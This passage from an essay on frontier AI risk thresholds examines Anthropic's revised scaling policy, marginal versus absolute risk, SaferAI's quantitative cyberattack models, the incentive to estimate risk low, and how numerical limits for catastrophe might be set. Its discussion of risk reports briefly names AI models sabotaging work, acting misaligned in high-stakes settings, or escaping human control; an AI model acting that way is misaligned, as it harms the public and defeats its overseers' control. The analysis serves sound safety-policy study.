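The five-company illustration shows when this argument works. If one company stops and its customers give up on AI, the yearly risk falls from 4.9% to 3.9%. If they move to the four remaining companies and raise the risk at each from 1% to 1.3%, the total rises to about 5.1%. The argument therefore depends on what rivals and customers would do. Anthropic can't know this with much confidence, and it has a commercial interest in judging it one way. Every other developer can make the same argument, and if they all act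 on it, none of them will stop.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain a second reason for the change. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he expects some people to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments". But Williams and Freund identify a real change in the starting point. Anthropic used to begin from strong future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were lax, whereas it now begins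 from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy distinguishes absolute risk, the total that remains after safeguards, from marginal risk, the amount Anthropic's systems add to the risk other developers' systems already pose. Koessler and colleagues had warned against counting competitors' systems in the baseline, and Stelling and colleagues object that companies that measure themselves against competitors could together weaken standards over time. Suppose the total risk starts at 1% a year and two companies take turns releasing models that each add 0.2 percentage points. After ten releases the total is 3%, although both companies can truthfully report that every release added very little.

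Anthropic has partly guarded against this. It must acknowledge significant absolute risk in its risk reports, even when its own contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Candid reports could therefore reveal a rise in total risk. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which Anthropic would stop while its rivals continued. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. When it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it does commit to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

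OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for this, including that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Allowing increases that are not "meaningful" has the same problem as allowing small marginal increases, because many small increases can add up to a large one.

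Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to view it more favourably, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable judgement of Anthropic's candour, but candour doesn't make the public any safer if the risk is too high. They add that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

### Probabilities in the companies' own documents

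OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, defines severe harm fairly exactly, as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition supplies only half of a risk threshold because it attaches no probability to that harm. An internal safety group assesses the remaining risk and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which commits it to deciding whether a risk is acceptable but not to any particular level of risk.

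Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't state a probability of catastrophe either. Its most exact figure is in a threshold for the pace of AI progress. The threshold is met when the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have before, and AI doing the research plausibly accounts for much of that doubling. This is a measurable KRI of a sort, though Anthropic has revised the wording twice since February and admits that the threshold has been hard to apply.

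In the version history on its website, Anthropic describes its new risk reports as documents that "quantify risk". The summary of the first one, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, gives its ratings in words. It rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible", that of automated research as "very low", and that of novel chemical or biological weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty". It concludes that the company's work so far passes a societal cost-benefit test. The report does use a figure to indicate how much harm sabotage could do, giving the example of a 50% proportional increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Readers can't convert that into a level of risk without knowing the original likelihood.

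Outside reviewers have found such ratings hard to check. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research, with access to some unpublished material, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Axios reported that in August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell from this change that the company thinks the risk has grown, but not by how much.

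The August report came close to the kind of risk model that SaferAI wants. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report defines risk as expected catastrophic harm and splits each part into the probability that a form of misalignment occurs, the harm it would do and the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The report then argues that these factors are "low", "very low" or "somewhat likely" to be favourable. Mowshowitz agrees with many of the verdicts but finds several of the arguments weak. The factors also need numerical values before they can be multiplied. If "low" means 1 in 10 for each of two factors, their product is 1 in 100, but if it means 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in a million.

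## Should the tolerable risk of catastrophe be given a number?

If Anthropic wrote "1 in 1,000" where it now writes "low", outsiders could dispute the figure and a regulator could compare it with a limit. Both SaferAI and Koessler et al. want developers to work towards numerical limits. Their argument has four premises, some of which support a limit less directly than others.

### The case for a number

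A company that releases a capable model accepts some risk, even if its managers never discuss a figure and nobody knows how large the risk is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al.) gives the example of a release that brings a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's help.

Outsiders also cannot check a limit that nobody has stated. SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* draws this lesson from nuclear power. Regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a core meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to argue instead that severe accidents were unlikely enough, which required estimating probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first systematic estimates, known as WASH-1400, in 1975. The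 new method made operators write down their unspoken assumptions, which critics could then challenge individually. The NRC later set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor-year.

The third premise is that setting a limit beforehand curbs motivated reasoning. A company that sees the risk estimate before setting a limit can usually find grounds for calling the risk acceptable. But a company can rewrite its own limit, as Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so this premise is much stronger for limits that someone else sets.

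Finally, common units allow a company to compare different dangers. Capability thresholds for hacking and for biology may permit very different levels of risk without anyone noticing, but measuring both risks in expected deaths or dollars would expose the mismatch. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would allow this comparison even without a limit. The limit adds an obligation to act on the estimates. Comparing a cyberattack that costs $500 million with an outbreak that kills 50 people also requires putting a price on a life, which many people are reluctant to do.

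### Unreliable probabilities

Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to risk thresholds is that AI risk estimates are poor. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) take the objection further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can normally rely on a record of similar events or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. There is no such record for extinction caused by AI, and no theory predicts how AI and society will affect each other. Forecasters are left with opinion, and Narayanan and Kapoor call putting percentages on it "pseudo-quantification". They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates.

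Their argument counts against reassuring estimates as much as alarming ones. A developer that cannot tell whether a risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million has no basis for calling it acceptable.

Experts from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed the problem with AI developers and officials at a workshop at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025. The OECD's account of the workshop, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (also the title of Koessler and colleagues' paper), has a section headed "Beware the analogy". Some participants pointed out that frontier systems are new and keep changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to list. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

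The history of nuclear risk assessment offers some support to both sides. When work on WASH-1400 began, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The NRC partly rejected the study's findings in 1979. Yet the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident that year developed through such events. The study helped find weak points well before anyone trusted its overall risk estimates. Reactor accidents are easier to assess than AI misuse in one respect, though, because an attacker deliberately looks for the weakest safeguard.

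### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI has tried to produce estimates for cyberattacks, where there is at least a history of crime to start from. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the damage from one type of attack:

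expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers calculated each attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of hackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. They first estimated every factor for attackers without AI. They then asked how each factor would change if the attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

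Nine of the 43 invited specialists answered these questions for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They gave best guesses and plausible bounds, discussed their differences and revised their figures. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted with different professional backgrounds. A computer simulation combined the answers into a range for total damage.

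In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional rise. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts expected current AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The other cause was a flaw in the method, in that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the extreme losses that had raised the baseline average.

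The estimates are very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the model, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

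A tenfold error matters more when the estimate is closer to the limit. If the limit is 1% a year, a tenfold error would not change the conclusion that an estimate of 0.01% is within the limit or that an estimate of 20% is over it. With an estimate of 0.5%, the true risk could be as high as 5%, so the estimate can't show whether the limit is met.

Fabien, a reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, doubted that breaking attacks into steps improves the estimate of total risk. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses make companies improve their defences, but SaferAI's models leave out both effects. Fabien argued that if experts agree about every step and still disagree about the total, multiplying the steps hides their disagreement inside a model that the organisers chose. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that an explicit model shows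 where the risk comes from. It admitted that it did not know whether the answers remain more accurate once combined, and it has not yet compared its models with real incidents. Fabien's argument about the total is probably stronger, but SaferAI's models are still useful for identifying which assumption people disagree about.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research group GovAI, reports the kind of estimate a risk threshold needs. In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and forecasters estimated the probability that at least one worm (a program that spreads by itself between computers) would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that AI had made the most powerful kind of exploit widely available to moderately skilled attackers.

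This work only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. Ransomware and worms have happened before, so experts can start from a known level of damage and adjust it. They have no such starting point for a loss of human control over AI, and SaferAI describes its planned work on that risk as more qualitative.

### The incentive to estimate low

A numerical limit gives a developer a reason to want a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a model's release depends on the estimate, a company can exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants and make that result look more precise than it is. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to involve more assessors, including outsiders. Companies could also split a risk into steps and give each to a different assessor. For a biological attack, each assessor might judge how much a model helps with one step: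 conceiving the attack, acquiring the agent, producing it in quantity, formulating it or releasing it.

Splitting the work makes it harder for one person to steer the total, but it gives little protection against a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each shade their probability down by a fifth, the product falls to about a third of its proper value:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A true risk of 3% would then appear as 1% and might pass. Outside assessors help only if their future contracts do not depend on the estimate they give.

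Capability thresholds create a similar temptation, as they did in Anthropic's old policy, but a numerical estimate at least lets an outsider see which factor looks too low.

### Capability thresholds as a substitute

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, prefers capability thresholds for now. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm but depend on estimates that nobody can yet make well. It calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between risk and compute thresholds because developers can test for capabilities, which have some connection to risk. The Forum accepts that capability thresholds can miss how people will use a system, and that risk thresholds would offer a more direct basis for decisions if robust estimation methods became available.

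Koessler and colleagues reply that capability thresholds tend to be based on whether a model could cause great harm, without accounting for how likely it is to do so. This can make them too strict or too lax. A model may have a dangerous ability that few malicious people can access, or that society has already learned to defend against. Testing the ability alone also doesn't show whether a safeguard removes half the risk or nearly all of it.

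In practice, developers already judge the remaining risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a second decision after a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer considers the model's abilities, its safeguards and society's resilience, and decides whether release is acceptable. The Forum's compromise therefore postpones the question of how much risk is too much. The Forum also says that developers cannot settle this question alone and that it requires public discussion.

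### Choosing the number

Regulators elsewhere have chosen limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying doesn't lead to one answer. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹, which is 100,000 times as strict, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. In their cost-benefit analysis, maritime regulators measured benefits by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

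Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how to set a risk threshold. The OECD and researchers in Oxford invited 379 people in autumn 2024, most of them from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support was lukewarm for basing a threshold on expert opinion, limits from other industries or cost-benefit analysis, each of which averaged about 0.6. Basing it on the risks people accept in everyday life averaged −0.02.

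The experts had firmer views on who should set the thresholds. They rejected thresholds set only by AI companies (−1.43) and, less strongly, thresholds set only by governments (−0.42). They favoured panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied that they are. Specialists' views on procedures also don't show how much risk the public would accept.

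Even a panel that agreed on all the facts could disagree widely about the number. The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers when a society should stop using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest version of the model, according to notes from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance's *Markus Academy Chad Jones 26 May 2023* (2023), a planner decides how many years to use AI so as to maximise

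probability of survival × utility from consumption

Suppose that each year of AI use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction, both compounding continuously, and that people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Suppose also that utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The planner then uses AI for 40 years. Consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction reaches 33%, the 1-in-3 gamble that Jones reports for logarithmic utility.

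If each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before (a risk aversion coefficient of 2), the planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. Even unlimited wealth would then raise welfare by only a sixth, so it could not justify a single gamble with a risk of extinction above one in seven.

The two cases assume the same technology and differ only in the value of extra wealth. Jones recommends neither result as a limit and says the answer depends on parameters that nobody can measure precisely. Longer lives would count for more than wealth, because the value of extra years does not shrink in the same way as people get richer.

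### Limits for extinction

Other industries' risk limits were never meant to cover the death of all eight billion people, and they yield very different figures when extended that far.

| Existing limit | Implied limit on the probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| British lower limit on individual risk: 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year |
| American launch limit: 10⁻⁴ expected casualties per launch | about 10⁻¹⁴ per launch |
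| Dutch nuclear limit: 10⁻⁵ / N² a year for 10 × N deaths | about 2 × 10⁻²³ a year |

The British rule applies to each person's risk of death, which equals the probability of extinction if everyone dies together. The American rule divides the permitted casualties by eight billion. The Dutch rule applies an extra penalty to large accidents. The strictest resulting limit is more than 10¹⁶ times lower than the most lenient.

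The American method of multiplying probability by severity is particularly doubtful here, because it treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction like 8,000 deaths a year in separate accidents. Survivors of accidents can compensate families, find the causes and change the rules, but extinction leaves nobody to do so. Average loss is a sensible guide for an insurer with thousands of policies, because good and bad years even out. Extinction exceeds any possible risk capacity, and no later years follow to offset the loss. The method also leaves out everyone who would have lived afterwards, unless the analyst decides to count them.

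Multiplying probability by harm can mislead even when the harm falls far short of extinction. Murray and colleagues note that rare, enormous losses may account for much of the expected damage from cyberattacks, and that experts find these losses hard to estimate intuitively. They suggest that decision-makers may prefer to use the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. For losses that nobody could recover from, a separate limit on probability would be better than a limit on probability times harm, because large benefits or a low estimate elsewhere could not then offset the danger. A limit on probability would still require the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless.

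### Stating, informing and deciding

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that developers or regulators should state a number, that the number should inform decisions, and that it should determine them. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues responded to these claims quite differently. They gave moderate support to expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), though almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed. They strongly supported using risk thresholds to inform deployment decisions (1.22). The average response to a strict rule forbidding deployment above the threshold was 0.00.

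The four premises mostly support stating a number. Publishing a limit lets people criticise the value judgement behind it, even if nobody can yet measure compliance. The OECD account warns of "quantification bias", where a precise figure hides how much of it is a value judgement. Whoever publishes a limit should therefore also publish the reasons for it.

A numerical limit can inform decisions once someone can estimate the risk with a range that reflects the real uncertainty. SaferAI's ransomware model just about meets that standard, and no existing model of extinction does. Koessler and colleagues suggest ways for such a limit to influence decisions without settling them. A company that exceeded it could be required to run further tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

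If a risk estimate is used to decide whether a model can be released, it has to be reliable enough to justify stopping the release, and it has to come from people who don't profit from the result. A strict rule also needs a default for cases where the estimated range includes the limit. Uncertainty counts against release if the developer has to show that the whole range lies below the limit, and in favour of release if a regulator has to show that the risk lies above it. For the worst risks, where the range may span several orders of magnitude, who bears the burden of proof could matter more than where the limit is set.
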